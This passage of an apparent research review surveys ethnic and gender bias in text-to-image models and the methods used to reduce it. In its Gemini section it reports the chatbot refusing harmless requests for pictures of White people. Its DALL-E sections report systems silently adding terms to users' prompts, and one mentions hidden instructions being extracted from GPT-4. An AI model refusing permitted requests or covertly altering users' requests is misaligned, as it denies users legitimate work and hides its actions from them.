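| Dropping the job title | "a software engineer that fixes bugs" becomes "a person that fixes bugs" | Removes the associations of the title but keeps those of the task |
| Changing the setting | "a surgeon" becomes "a surgeon in a supermarket" | Adds associations with the people usually photographed in that place |
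| Paraphrasing | "a photo of a surgeon" becomes "a headshot of a surgeon" | Adds associations with a type of picture, such as a corporate portrait |
| Changing the language | English becomes Arabic | Brings in captions from other countries, or confuses a model that knows little Arabic |

Dropping the job title changes the prompt less than it appears to, because text encoders give similar vectors to phrases that occur in similar contexts. The vector for "fixes bugs" is probably close to the one for "programmer". Captions about debugging also tend to accompany pictures of programmers. The image network can therefore draw a programmer even when the prompt doesn't mention one, and guidance strengthens the association.

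A simple formula shows how much dropping the title could achieve. Let $r$ be the probability that the task leads the model to draw the expected professional, $b_1$ the Black share among its pictures of that profession, and $b_0$ the Black share among its pictures of people in general. The Black share for the task is then roughly

$$r\,b_1 + (1-r)\,b_0$$

Suppose 2% of the software engineers a model draws are Black, compared with 10% of the people it draws in general. If a prompt for someone who "fixes bugs" produces a software engineer 80% of the time and a person from the general default otherwise, 3.6% of the figures will be Black. If "writes emails" produces a software engineer only 10% of the time, the share will be 9.2%. No choice of task can raise the share above 10%, because that is the model's default for people in general.

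The formula is only a rough guide, because real models do not generate a profession first and a person second. But it fits the software engineer experiment, where the ethnicity scores were high with both prompt styles.

### Describing the job instead of naming it

*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of job descriptions. For each of 150 occupations, the researchers compared a prompt that used the job title, such as "a photo of an accountant", with one that described the work, such as a request for a person "who manages finances for others as a profession". Altogether they ran 3,630 prompts in nine languages on five models, generated 100 pictures per prompt and model, and used FairFace to label each figure's gender. They then measured how far the shares of men and women were from 50%.

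Descriptions reduced the gender skew on average, but a substantial skew remained. How much they reduced it depended heavily on the model and the language. When the prompt explicitly asked for a woman, the models drew almost only women.

Job titles mostly produced portraits, while descriptions often produced people busy with a task in front of a detailed background. With descriptions, the models needed about 10% more attempts to produce 100 pictures with a visible face, so an ethnicity audit that used descriptions would have fewer clear faces to label.

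Friedrich and colleagues did not analyse ethnicity, but they remark that two of the models over-represented White men as accountants in five European languages. Their remark is based on example pictures rather than a count, and it does not show whether descriptions changed the ethnic make-up.

### Moving the person to another setting

Placing a surgeon in a supermarket might weaken the usual image of a surgeon by adding things that models associate with shoppers. Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ContextBias* with 92 roles and 1,656 prompts. Some prompts gave no setting, some gave one that suited the role, and others gave an unrelated one, such as a park or a laundromat. FLUX.1, SD XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image each generated ten pictures per prompt, or 66,240 in total.

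GPT-5-mini, a vision-language model, then recorded 30 attributes of each picture, including gender, age, clothing, objects and camera angle. For each attribute, Kolli and colleagues calculated how strongly the pictures concentrated on a few labels:

$$B = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the labels and $K$ is the number of possible labels. A score of 0 means all labels are equally common, and a score of 1 means every picture has the same label. The researchers calculated one score for all roles pooled and one for each role, then averaged the per-role scores.

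| Attributes and method | No setting | Unrelated setting |
|---|---|---|
| All attributes, roles pooled | 0.452 | 0.499 |
| All attributes, average within each role | 0.724 | 0.694 |
| Attributes of people, roles pooled | 0.457 | 0.499 |
| Attributes of people, average within each role | 0.757 | 0.721 |

The unrelated settings made the pictures of each role slightly more varied but the whole collection less so. Kolli and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar settings make pictures of different roles more like a shared default.

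An invented example with ethnicity shows how both changes can happen at once. Suppose a model's lawyers are 90% White and 10% Black, and its caregivers are 90% Black and 10% White. With equal numbers of each role, the pooled pictures are half White and half Black, so the pooled score is 0. The score within each role is 0.53. Now suppose the model draws both roles as 85% White and 15% Black when the setting is a park. The pooled score rises to 0.39, and the within-role average falls to 0.39. Each role has become more varied, but the Black share of all the pictures has dropped from 50% to 15%.

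If ethnicity behaved like this in real models, a new setting would slightly increase the number of Black lawyers and greatly reduce the number of Black caregivers. The scores cannot show whether this happens, because they measure how concentrated the labels are, not which label becomes more common.

Prompt length alone does not seem to explain the effect, because settings that suited the role lowered the overall pooled score by 0.027. For the attributes of people, however, even suitable settings raised the score slightly, by 0.016, compared with 0.039 for unrelated settings in the same analysis.

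Kolli and colleagues' clearest examples of persistence concern gender. Between 98% and 100% of the engineers were men, depending on the model, and the setting made no significant difference. Men made up 85% to 99% of the web developers, and that share changed significantly with the setting in two of the four models.

The list of attributes has no category for ethnicity. It includes skin tone (light, medium or dark), but no skin tone appears in either of Kolli and colleagues' tables of persistent associations. The skin-tone labels are also unreliable for some models. In a check with prompts that stated the attribute, GPT-5-mini's label matched the prompt for all of Qwen-Image's pictures, about 73% of those from the two Stable Diffusion models and only 50% of those from FLUX.1. The mismatches could come from labelling errors or from the image model failing to follow the prompt. Either way,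 *ContextBias* provides no direct evidence that Black or Arab figures stay rare when the setting changes.

### Paraphrasing the same request

Kolli and colleagues also report that for 93.3% of the pairs of roles and labels, such as "baker" and "apron", a chi-squared test found no significant difference when the prompt was paraphrased or when one location or activity was swapped for another.

That figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because most of the labels are rare. The average label appeared in 1.2% of the pictures, or 1.8% for attributes of people, and each prompt produced ten pictures per model. A test on so few cases can miss a large change. Suppose two wordings together produce 2 Black figures in 20 pictures and a third produces 3 in 10. The share of Black figures triples from 10% to 30%, but the test would find no significant difference (p = 0.17) and the pair would count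 as unaffected.

The p-values also suggest that many of the tests had very few labelled pictures to compare. They averaged 0.72, but would have averaged about 0.5 if wording had no effect and the labels were common. Labels for the camera's position and focus were far more common, appearing in 23.5% of pictures on average, and only 64.9% of those pairs were unaffected. Camera attributes may be more sensitive to wording than attributes of people, but the tests also had a better chance of detecting a change in them.

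Gupta and Brown compared paraphrases more directly. They used five templates for each occupation, including "a photo of a programmer", "a headshot of a programmer" and "a person working as a programmer", and generated twenty pictures per template with each Stable Diffusion version. Their sensitivity index is the standard deviation of the share of men across the five templates.

| Model | Average spread across templates (percentage points) |
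|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 9.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 12.0 |
| SD XL | 12.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 13.3 |

Gupta and Brown conclude that newer versions are more sensitive to phrasing, but part of the spread between templates is chance. If each template had its own independent batch of twenty images, chance alone would produce a spread of up to about 9 points at the levels of gender skew they found. Wording may therefore have mattered little in the oldest version, but it had a real effect in the newest. Chance may have contributed less than this calculation suggests, because they reused the same twenty random seeds for every template.

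The prompt's wording can have made little difference for the most skewed jobs. Across all five templates combined, 97% to 100% of each version's programmers were men, so no template can have produced more than three women in its twenty pictures. Results for occupations that mostly employ women varied more with the wording.

Two lessons from these gender results probably apply to ethnicity: an audit with a single template can misjudge a model, and a very strong default can persist through every neutral paraphrase. The size of the rewording effect probably doesn't carry over, because in Balestri's audit small changes of wording greatly shifted the share of men but hardly affected the racial labels.

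One likely reason is that most neutral phrases produce the same default ethnicity in a given model, whereas words like "nurse" and "engineer" shift gender in opposite directions. Swapping one neutral phrase for another would then change the ethnic mix very little. Gupta and Brown's pictures could help test this, but the published racial shares combine all five templates.

### Changing the language

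Friedrich and colleagues found gender skew in all nine languages they tested, including Arabic. Its strength varied by language, with no clear link to grammar. In one model, MultiFusion, the skew was much worse with Spanish prompts than with French ones, although both languages distinguish male and female job titles in the same way, as Rinner (2025) points out in a university statement on the study.

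Prompts in a language that a model was not trained on gave misleadingly good gender scores. The scores were close to what coin flips would produce, but the pictures were often nearly random and matched the prompts poorly. In some cases, a model had to generate thousands of pictures to produce 100 with a visible face. MultiFusion was not trained on Arabic, while AltDiffusion, another of the models, officially supports it. An auditor who tries Arabic prompts therefore has to check that the pictures show the requested profession before counting who appears in them, because a model that handles Arabic poorly could otherwise look fairer than one that handles it well.

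In Klassert and colleagues' audit, the clearest evidence on language and ethnicity, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated far fewer Black people for German prompts than for English ones. Changing the prompt's language can therefore make the gap much worse.

### Arabic words and Arabic letters

An Arabic prompt might produce more Arab figures, because Arabic captions often accompany pictures taken in Arab countries, but the figures could also be more stereotyped. *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) introduces a score for how far models follow the language or script of a prompt at the expense of its meaning. It found that when a prompt isn't in English, models often produce culturally stereotypical pictures even if the text describes nothing of the kind, and that such pictures frequently went along with the tendency it scores.

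Struppek and Hintersdorf (2022) found in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* that replacing a single Latin letter in an English prompt with a near-identical character from another script can change how DALL-E 2 depicts people. With only Latin letters, the model drew women of various cultural backgrounds. When the replacement came from Arabic, Korean or Indian script, the facial features, clothing and jewellery changed to match stereotypes of the corresponding culture.

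The meaning of the prompt had not changed, so the model must have linked the script itself with a type of person. The text encoder is a likely place for this link, and Struppek and Hintersdorf propose retraining it to ignore changes of script. Models newer than DALL-E 2 may react differently.

The results of *SoS* and the single-letter experiment suggest that Arabic text can make Arab figures appear more often, but it may do so partly by adding robes and headscarves. Neither was designed to count how many engineers or doctors look Arab.

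In DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4, a language model rewrites every prompt and translates it into English, so an Arabic prompt can affect the image only through that English text.

### When the system rewords the prompt

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, examined this rewriting in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. Users typically cannot turn the rewriting off. Developers using the API can see the rewritten prompt, but people using the websites cannot.

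The WORLDVIEW test set starts from 280 everyday prompts in 14 subject areas, including work. Each has a plain English version, such as "a living room", and 31 versions that add a place and use a language spoken there, for a total of 8,960 prompts. Five of the 31 versions are in Arabic, for Egypt, Lebanon, Morocco, Palestine and Saudi Arabia.

Urman and colleagues first measured how far each revised prompt was from the revised version of the plain prompt. They turned both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and took the cosine distance between them. The United States had the lowest average distance in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, so the revised text for "a living room" was most like the text for an American living room. Finland with Finnish prompts had the highest, at up to 0.47, and the Middle Eastern and North African places followed closely. A large distance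 isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Cairo should look different from one in Chicago, so the details the language model adds matter more.

The researchers listed the words that the systems added unusually often for each place. For the five Arabic combinations, the table gives examples that ranked in the top ten for at least one system.

| Place | Clothing | Other words |
|---|---|---|
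| Egypt | galabeya | pyramid, sphinx, palm, desert |
| Lebanon | none | cedar, Mediterranean, olive, hummus |
| Morocco | djellaba, caftan | mosaic, minaret, mint, spice |
| Palestine | keffiyeh, thobe | olive, limestone, dome, mosque |
| Saudi Arabia | thobe, abaya, ghutra | desert, palm, dune, Islamic |

In prompts about Saudi Arabia, the systems added words such as "desert" and "thobe" (a long robe) in every subject area, including work. When asked for a person doing sports in Egypt, DALL-E 3 described somebody "of Egyptian descent" in ordinary light sportswear but in a stereotypical setting, running along the Nile with the pyramids in the background.

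Urman and colleagues also measured uniformity with a flattening score, which is high when distinctive words make up much of the added vocabulary and appear in prompts on many different subjects. Swiss and Nordic places scored highest because the systems inserted snow and mountains almost everywhere, while some Arabic combinations scored only moderately. Prompt revision therefore stereotypes many cultures, though it stereotypes a person in Saudi Arabia through clothes and a person in Switzerland mostly through scenery.

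### Does the rewriting cause the stereotypes?

Image models have biases of their own, so they might produce stereotyped pictures even without prompt rewriting. To separate the effect of rewriting from these biases, Urman and colleagues gave both the original prompts and the versions revised by GPT Image 1.5's system to two open models that do not rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 dev. They kept all other settings the same and had a vision-language model describe the pictures. The main test covered English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India.

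The revised prompts moved the pictures further from the plain version for all four countries with FLUX.2 and for three of the four with SDXL Lightning. They also added recognisable stereotypes. With FLUX.2, the share of picture descriptions that mentioned a desert rose from 0% to 14% for Australia, and the share that mentioned a kurta, a long loose shirt, rose from 8% to 17% for India.

Only the text differed, which is strong evidence that the rewriting caused the change in these four cases. For India, rewriting was not the only cause, since the image models drew some traditional Indian clothing from the original prompts too.

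The test did not include any Arab country. In a smaller test with Swiss prompts in German, French and Italian, changing the language and revising the prompt each had an effect, so the finding isn't limited to English-speaking countries. Rewriting a prompt to add "thobe" probably produces more people in robes, but nobody has measured how many more.

The audit also measures cultural stereotyping, not the shares of ethnic groups in professions. Nearly all of its prompts name a place, unlike a neutral prompt such as "a software engineer". A system could dress every Saudi figure in a thobe and still never draw an Arab engineer when the prompt names no place.

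### Ethnicity in a revised neutral prompt

Two examples published by Urman and colleagues show how revision can affect a prompt that names neither a place nor an ethnicity. DALL-E 3 expanded "a family" into an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father and three children, one Black, one South Asian and one Middle Eastern. Imagen 4 expanded "a couple" into a beach scene with hair colours, clothes and a sunset, but no mention of ethnicity.

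In the first case, the language model specified everyone's ethnicity before the image model started, while in the second it did not, so the image model's default applied. This could help explain why DALL-E 3 drew more Black workers than the other models in Klassert and colleagues' audit, while Imagen 4 Fast drew hardly any in Mucher and colleagues' tests. Two examples cannot establish this, especially as they come from different prompts. But Urman and colleagues released the revised prompts, so other researchers could count how often each system adds "Black" or "Middle Eastern" to the plain prompts about work.

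Some newer open models also process the prompt with a language model, which follows a built-in instruction called a system prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* compares four such models with four that use older text encoders. The 1,024 test prompts have four levels of detail, from a bare job title to a long description written by a language model. The models that use a language model produced more skewed output at every level, and the skew grew as the prompts became more detailed. The prompt "A female civil engineer" often produced White women with blonde hair, so specifying the gender did not weaken the default to White figures.

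The researchers then removed the built-in instruction from two models. They scored the skew in ethnicity from 0, for equal shares of seven groups, to 1, the maximum.

| Model | Ethnicity score with the built-in instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.826 | 0.809 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.828 | 0.799 |

The instruction slightly increases the ethnic skew, but most of the skew remains without it. The scores do not show whether Black or Middle Eastern figures became more common.

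The same study also tested keeping the instruction and having the language model rewrite the user's prompt to reduce bias. For bare job titles, the average score for gender, age, ethnicity and appearance fell from 0.859 to 0.850 for Qwen-Image and rose from 0.857 to 0.862 for SANA 1.5. One rewrite changed "A doctor" to "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which varies the setting but still doesn't specify the doctor's ethnicity.

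## Ways to close the gap and what they cost

Neutral rewording rarely helps, so users who want more varied pictures have to describe who should appear in them. Developers can also change the sampling settings, the model or the instructions their products add to a prompt.

### Naming an ethnicity

The surest way to get a picture of a Black engineer is to specify in the prompt that the engineer is Black. Image models mostly produce what such prompts specify, and viewers in Wei and colleagues' test recognised nearly all of the resulting Black figures but fewer than half of the Middle Eastern ones. A prompt for an Arab engineer is therefore less likely to produce someone viewers see as Arab. It may also produce the same bearded man each time, because SD XL's Middle Eastern faces look so alike.

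The main cost is that users have to know about the gap and choose a group for every picture.

Nizam and Davis report that asking for dark skin changes the output a lot, while asking for light skin changes it very little. They attribute this to captions, which mention dark skin much more often than light skin.

### Asking for diversity in general

A user can also ask for diversity without naming a group. Raza and colleagues tested this with five models and five roles: chief executive, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete. They compared a neutral prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", with a version that added diversity instructions, and generated ten pictures for each combination.

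The table averages their published shares over the four roles other than athlete.

| Model | Black share, neutral | Black share, diversity request | White share, neutral | White share, diversity request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 8% | 5% | 3% | 18% |
| Imagen 4 | 3% | 18% | 70% | 8% |
| FLUX.1 | 3% | 24% | 80% | 48% |
| SD XL Turbo | 13% | 63% | 83% | 0% |
| Grok-2 | 3% | 40% | 73% | 8% |

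FLUX.1's images became more varied overall. Its images of software engineers went from 70% White and 30% Asian to a third each Asian, Black and White, but its images of nurses hardly changed. DALL-E 3 produced mostly Asian figures with the neutral prompts and still did afterward, except for chief executives.

With the diversity prompts, SD XL Turbo's images of nurses went from all White to all Black, and its images of teachers from all White to all Asian. Raza and colleagues call this overcorrection, and it affected gender too. Grok-2 drew no women as chief executives or software engineers for the neutral prompts and only women for the diversity prompts.

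Ten pictures are too few to measure a share precisely, but chance cannot explain a change from none to all. The published shares cover only Asian, Black and White figures, so the experiment cannot show whether a request for diversity produces any Arab figures.

Overcorrection is not very surprising, because diversity is a property of a set of pictures and a diffusion model usually draws each picture without any information about the others. If the first three engineers are White, it cannot compensate by making the fourth Arab. The best it can do is draw the kind of person shown in photographs captioned with words like "diverse", and those photographs probably show few White men.

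D'Aloisio and colleagues ended their prompts for Stable Diffusion 3 with a longer request, "such that it fairly represents different genders and ethnicities", and concluded that this was not effective either.

### Splitting a batch of pictures between groups

Target-based prompting, the method that Nizam and Davis propose, makes the set diverse without asking any one picture to be. The user picks a target distribution, and a language model writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian". The software then divides the pictures among the prompts. Out of $N$ pictures, a group with target share $q_i$ gets

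$$N_i \approx q_i N$$

rounded to a whole number. For 20 pictures of a software engineer, two possible targets give these numbers:

| Group in the prompt | Equal shares of four groups | Census of England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| White | 5 | 16 |
| Asian | 5 | 2 |
| Black | 5 | 1 |
| Arab | 5 | 0 |
| Mixed or other | – | 1 |

The census target produces no Arab engineers in a batch of 20 pictures, because just under 0.6% of 20 is about a tenth of a picture. With rounding, Arabs would get a picture only in batches of about 90 or more. The software could instead choose the group for each picture at random, using the target shares as probabilities. Arabs would then appear at the target rate in the long run, but individual batches would vary a good deal.

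Giving each group an equal share of the prompts may still leave some groups under-represented in the images. If five prompts ask for an Arab engineer and viewers recognise about half of the resulting figures as Arab, the batch will appear to contain only two or three Arab engineers.

Nizam and Davis tested their method on 30 occupations, with 50 pictures of each before and after applying it. For ten high-status occupations, the share of figures with the two darkest Fitzpatrick skin types rose from under 2% to 30% when the target gave every group an equal share. They also measured how far the shares of light, medium and dark skin were from a third each, using the sum of squared gaps. Equal shares score 0, and a model that draws only one skin tone scores 0.67.

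| Model | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 (a Stable Diffusion variant) | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SD XL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

When Raza and colleagues asked SD XL Turbo for diversity, it produced only Black nurses. Dividing up the batch brought its output close to an even spread of skin tones, which suggests that the vague request caused the problem, not an inability to draw different people.

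Nizam and Davis also tried EntiGen, an earlier method that uses fixed prompt variations, on Realistic Vision. Its error was 0.378, about three times the error with no intervention, because it gave dark skin to 78% of figures in high-status jobs and 93% of those in low-status jobs.

These results are good, but they cover only skin tone. Nizam and Davis chose not to judge race from pictures, so they have no count of Black or Arab figures. They also did not test whether the added words changed clothing or backgrounds, which matters most for Arab figures because of the risk of stereotyped clothing.

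The method works with any model that accepts text, and it adds less than half a second per new prompt. But it only works if the user wants a set of pictures and is willing to choose a target.

### Searching for better settings

People who run an open model themselves can change how it samples. SustainDiffusion, a method by d'Aloisio and colleagues, automates this for Stable Diffusion 3 with a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far.

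1. The program creates 30 random candidates. Each has a guidance scale from 0 to 20, between 25 and 80 denoising steps, up to 20 keywords to add to the prompt and up to 25 keywords to avoid. A weight sets how strongly the keywords count. They include "photograph", "ambitious" and "supportive".
2. With each candidate's settings, Stable Diffusion 3 draws twenty portraits of a software engineer who codes.
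3. BLIP labels each figure's gender and ethnicity. YOLO, a program that detects objects, scores picture quality by how confidently it recognises what is in the picture. The search also records energy use.
4. The program keeps the five candidates with the best trade-offs between low bias, high quality and low energy use. It mixes their settings and changes some at random to create new candidates.
5. It repeats this for 25 generations, which takes about 20 hours on one graphics card.

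D'Aloisio and colleagues ran several reduced versions of the search to find out which parts mattered. The skews are max-min scores, so 0 means equal shares.

| Version | Gender skew | Ethnic skew | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Random candidates | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Search over guidance scale and steps only | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Search for picture quality only, with keywords | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
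| Full search | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Changing the guidance scale and the number of steps without changing the prompt removed most of the ethnic skew but hardly any of the gender skew. Even optimizing only for clear pictures halved the ethnic skew.

This fits the idea that guidance exaggerates ethnic associations. Suppose that at a guidance scale of 1, a model draws 60% of its engineers from one of two ethnic groups and 98.5% of them as men, while people in general are evenly split on both. Under the idealised formula for guidance, a scale of 7 raises the ethnic share to 94% and the share of men to almost 100%. Returning the scale to 1 would remove most of the ethnic skew, but the gender skew would only fall from 1.00 to 0.97, because the model already associated the job with men before guidance exaggerated the association.

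The experiment does not prove this explanation, because it changed the number of steps as well as the guidance scale. Weak guidance also makes images follow the prompt less closely, and BLIP may label vaguer faces more or less at random, which would lower the measured skew. The rise in the quality score is only mildly reassuring, since YOLO can detect a person with high confidence in an image that looks nothing like a software engineer.

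The full search's score of 0.31 probably understates the bias as well. Scores on batches of twenty vary by chance, and even a perfectly even model would average 0.23, so a search that picks the lowest scores will pick some batches that scored low by chance. When d'Aloisio and colleagues applied the search's best settings to all 56 software tasks, the results were better than the defaults on every measure of bias and energy for 33 tasks and worse on every measure for 4. Compared with settings drawn at random for each task, they were better for 14 and worse for 17. Much of the benefit on new prompts may therefore come from moving away from the defaults, which doesn't require a 20-hour search.

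The max-min score can fall even if no Arab figures appear. A batch with seven White figures, seven Asian, six Black and no Arab ones scores 0.35, which is close to the averages above. The study gives no separate shares for Black or Arab figures. BLIP could also only label figures as Arab, Asian, Black or White this time, so it may have labelled some who looked Indian or Latino as Arab.

### Steering and fine-tuning

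Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich and others proposed in 2023, was an early attempt to intervene while the image is being generated. According to AlDahoul and colleagues, it uses a fairness instruction written by the user to add a term to the guidance formula. It needs no training, but it needs access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed product cannot use it. The original tests concerned gender in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

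In Nizam and Davis's comparison, Fair Diffusion more than halved the skin-tone error for high-status jobs, from 0.179 to 0.077. For low-status jobs, the model already drew many dark-skinned people. Fair Diffusion shifted skin tones even darker, and the error nearly doubled, from 0.087 to 0.170. A correction that always shifts in one direction therefore helps only where the original skew is in the opposite direction. Later methods adjust text vectors or internal features separately for each person, though several have no option for Arab figures.

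Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it a little further. AlDahoul and colleagues built SDXL-Inc ("inclusive") by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained twelve sets of these parameters, one for each combination of six ethnic groups and two genders.

SDXL-Inc adds twelve sets of weights to Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), one for each combination of group and gender. The training pictures came from SDXL itself, which drew people in 21 professions from prompts that named a group and a gender, such as "a Middle Eastern female doctor". One set was trained on the pictures of Middle Eastern women, with captions that mentioned only the profession, so when it is loaded, the plain word "doctor" produces a Middle Eastern woman. For every new picture, SDXL-Inc picks one of the twelve sets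 at random, with probabilities that match the user's target.

AlDahoul and colleagues also tried a much simpler method that left SD XL itself unchanged. GPT-4 checked whether each prompt mentioned a profession but no ethnicity or gender, and supplied what was missing so that the software could insert a randomly chosen group. The table compares both methods with the original model. The target is an equal share of 16.7% for each of six groups.

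| Job | Black: SD XL | Black: SDXL-Inc | Black: GPT-4 | Middle Eastern: SD XL | Middle Eastern: SDXL-Inc | Middle Eastern: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 15.7% | 17.1% | 17.0% | 18.1% | 20.5% | 19.9% |
| Doctor | 6.1% | 17.5% | 16.9% | 22.6% | 27.7% | 23.5% |
| Manager | 13.4% | 16.3% | 16.8% | 10.2% | 26.8% | 22.6% |
| Accountant | 2.8% | 16.5% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 27.9% | 22.3% |
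| Nurse | 23.6% | 17.0% | 16.8% | 3.0% | 23.1% | 20.6% |
| Security guard | 87.5% | 19.8% | 17.8% | 1.4% | 15.8% | 14.0% |

Both methods brought the share of Black figures close to the target in every job, including accountant, which was not used in training. They corrected both under- and over-representation, which Fair Diffusion failed to do.

The Middle Eastern shares look too high for most jobs, probably because the program labelled many Latino figures Middle Eastern. Among SDXL-Inc's doctors and managers, Latino and Middle Eastern figures together make up 33.3%, which matches the target for two groups, so the true Middle Eastern share is probably close to 16.7%.

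Twelve rounds of fine-tuning achieved little more here than inserting a word into the prompt. Fine-tuning can still be useful when a system has to keep the prompt as the user wrote it. It also worked better on unusual prompts than ITI-GEN, which learns special tokens from reference photographs and adds them to the prompt. With prompts such as "a mechanic with a guitar", the fine-tuned model, SDXL-Inc, drew the intended group 76% of the time on average, compared with 50% for ITI-GEN. SDXL-Inc's rate fell to 60% on the prompt about a person with green hair and glasses.

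A less visible drawback is that SDXL-Inc's training images of Middle Eastern doctors came from SD XL itself, whose Middle Eastern faces were the most alike of any group. SDXL-Inc can therefore produce more Middle Eastern doctors without making their faces more varied. SDXL-Div, a version of SD XL that AlDahoul and colleagues trained on Flickr photographs, addresses the lack of variety instead. Its training set included 1,551 faces that their program labelled Middle Eastern.

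### OpenAI's hidden corrections

Most people use commercial products, where only the provider can make these changes. In July 2022 OpenAI began applying a correction in DALL-E 2 when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* gives "firefighter" as an example of such a prompt and describes the aim as reflecting the diversity of the world's population.

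OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. That number is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because it could mean a rise from 1% to 12% of users or from 8% to 96%. Naik and Nushi later found no Black people in DALL-E 2's pictures for most of the occupations they tested.

The announcement did not explain the technique, but users soon noticed that their images contained words they had not asked for. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, who found this surprising because generated images rarely contain coherent text unless it is in the prompt. The stray words suggest that the system was quietly adding terms to users' prompts.

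DALL-E 3 received more explicit instructions. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) recounts Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben's description of instructions that Leben extracted from GPT-4 in December 2023. These required the language model to state each person's gender and ancestry, and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". The rule had disappeared by the next month. Audits of DALL-E 3 have reached very different results, and if that account is right, when they ran and which product they used could help explain why.

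Users complained about such rewriting because it changed pictures they had planned. One developer asked for a girl named Kate making pizza with friends, and the rewritten prompt made the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. Another person found that a character's ethnicity changed from one storyboard image to the next. These are individual reports, but such changes are a problem for anyone who needs consistent characters. Popular AI also cites an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images, and automatic rewriting of all kinds cut DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%.

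### Google's suspension of Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate pictures of people, then withdrew it about three weeks later. Users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), and Gemini had apparently refused some requests for pictures of White people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* describes pictures that often underrepresented White people or even left them out.

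Gemini's critics had a good case. The historical pictures were false and would have misled users who trusted them. The refusals were arguably worse, because drawing one group on request but not another treats people unequally. Gemini also applied a contested choice about who should appear without letting users see it or turn it off.

Google accepted most of this. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, blamed two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range is clearly wrong, and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised changes to product guidelines and testing before launch.

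Raghavan still defended the original aim, arguing that Gemini has users all over the world and that somebody who asks for football players probably does not want them all to have the same ethnicity. This defence is reasonable for neutral prompts, and the failure does not refute it, but neutral prompts are hard to recognise. GPT-4's check in the SD XL experiment skipped any prompt that named a country, nationality or ethnicity, so it would have left "a German soldier in 1943" alone. It would probably have randomised "a Supreme Court justice in 1850", because that prompt names no group.

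### What developers do now

OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4o's image generator suggest that a developer can increase variety without making historical pictures less accurate. OpenAI tested prompts such as "a happy person", "a doctor" and "three construction workers" separately from prompts with one expected answer, such as "The founding fathers".

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Black share, one person | 0% | 19% |
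| Middle Eastern share, one person | 2% | 5% |
| Black share, groups | 3% | 21% |
| Middle Eastern share, groups | 1% | 1% |
| Pictures with the expected people | 92% | 97% |

By this count, the Black share rose from zero to more than one-seventh, which would be an equal share among the seven groups. The Middle Eastern share stayed low and did not change in group pictures. OpenAI used an automatic labeller, and the prompts mixed occupations with other descriptions, so the shares for professional roles could differ.

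OpenAI argues that no single balance is correct and that users can specify whom they want to see. It planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training, and eventually to adapt neutral prompts to the user's location. The location change would help users in Arab countries see Arab engineers, but it could make Arab engineers even rarer in pictures for users elsewhere.

It is unclear whether the improvement lasted. Neither OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor the card for version 2.5 gives demographic shares. In independent tests, GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2 still drew most lone figures as White or light-skinned.

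Google's Imagen 4 Fast rarely draws Black people either. Google may have weakened its correction after the Gemini episode, but this is a guess. In contrast, *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* covers 400 pictures of hospital executives from each of three products and reports that 51.5% of the executives drawn by a version of Imagen were White, compared with 75.0% for Midjourney and 94.5% for DALL-E.

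Political pressure in the United States has run against such corrections. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. One of its examples is a model that changed the race of historical figures in pictures, apparently Gemini. The order applies only to government purchases and sets no target for who should appear in a picture.

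### The methods compared

| Method | Access needed | Effect on Black share | Effect on Arab share | Image quality | Risk of overcorrection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an ethnicity | Prompt | Nearly all figures recognisably Black when requested | Fewer than half recognisably Middle Eastern when requested | Little direct evidence | Low for shares, high for stereotyped looks |
| General request for diversity | Prompt | Fell slightly in one model, rose by 15 to 50 points in four | Not published | Not measured | High |
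| Target-based prompting | Prompt and a language model | Not counted, but dark skin rose from under 2% to 30% in high-status jobs | Not counted | Described as unchanged, with clothing and setting untested | Low if the model follows the prompts |
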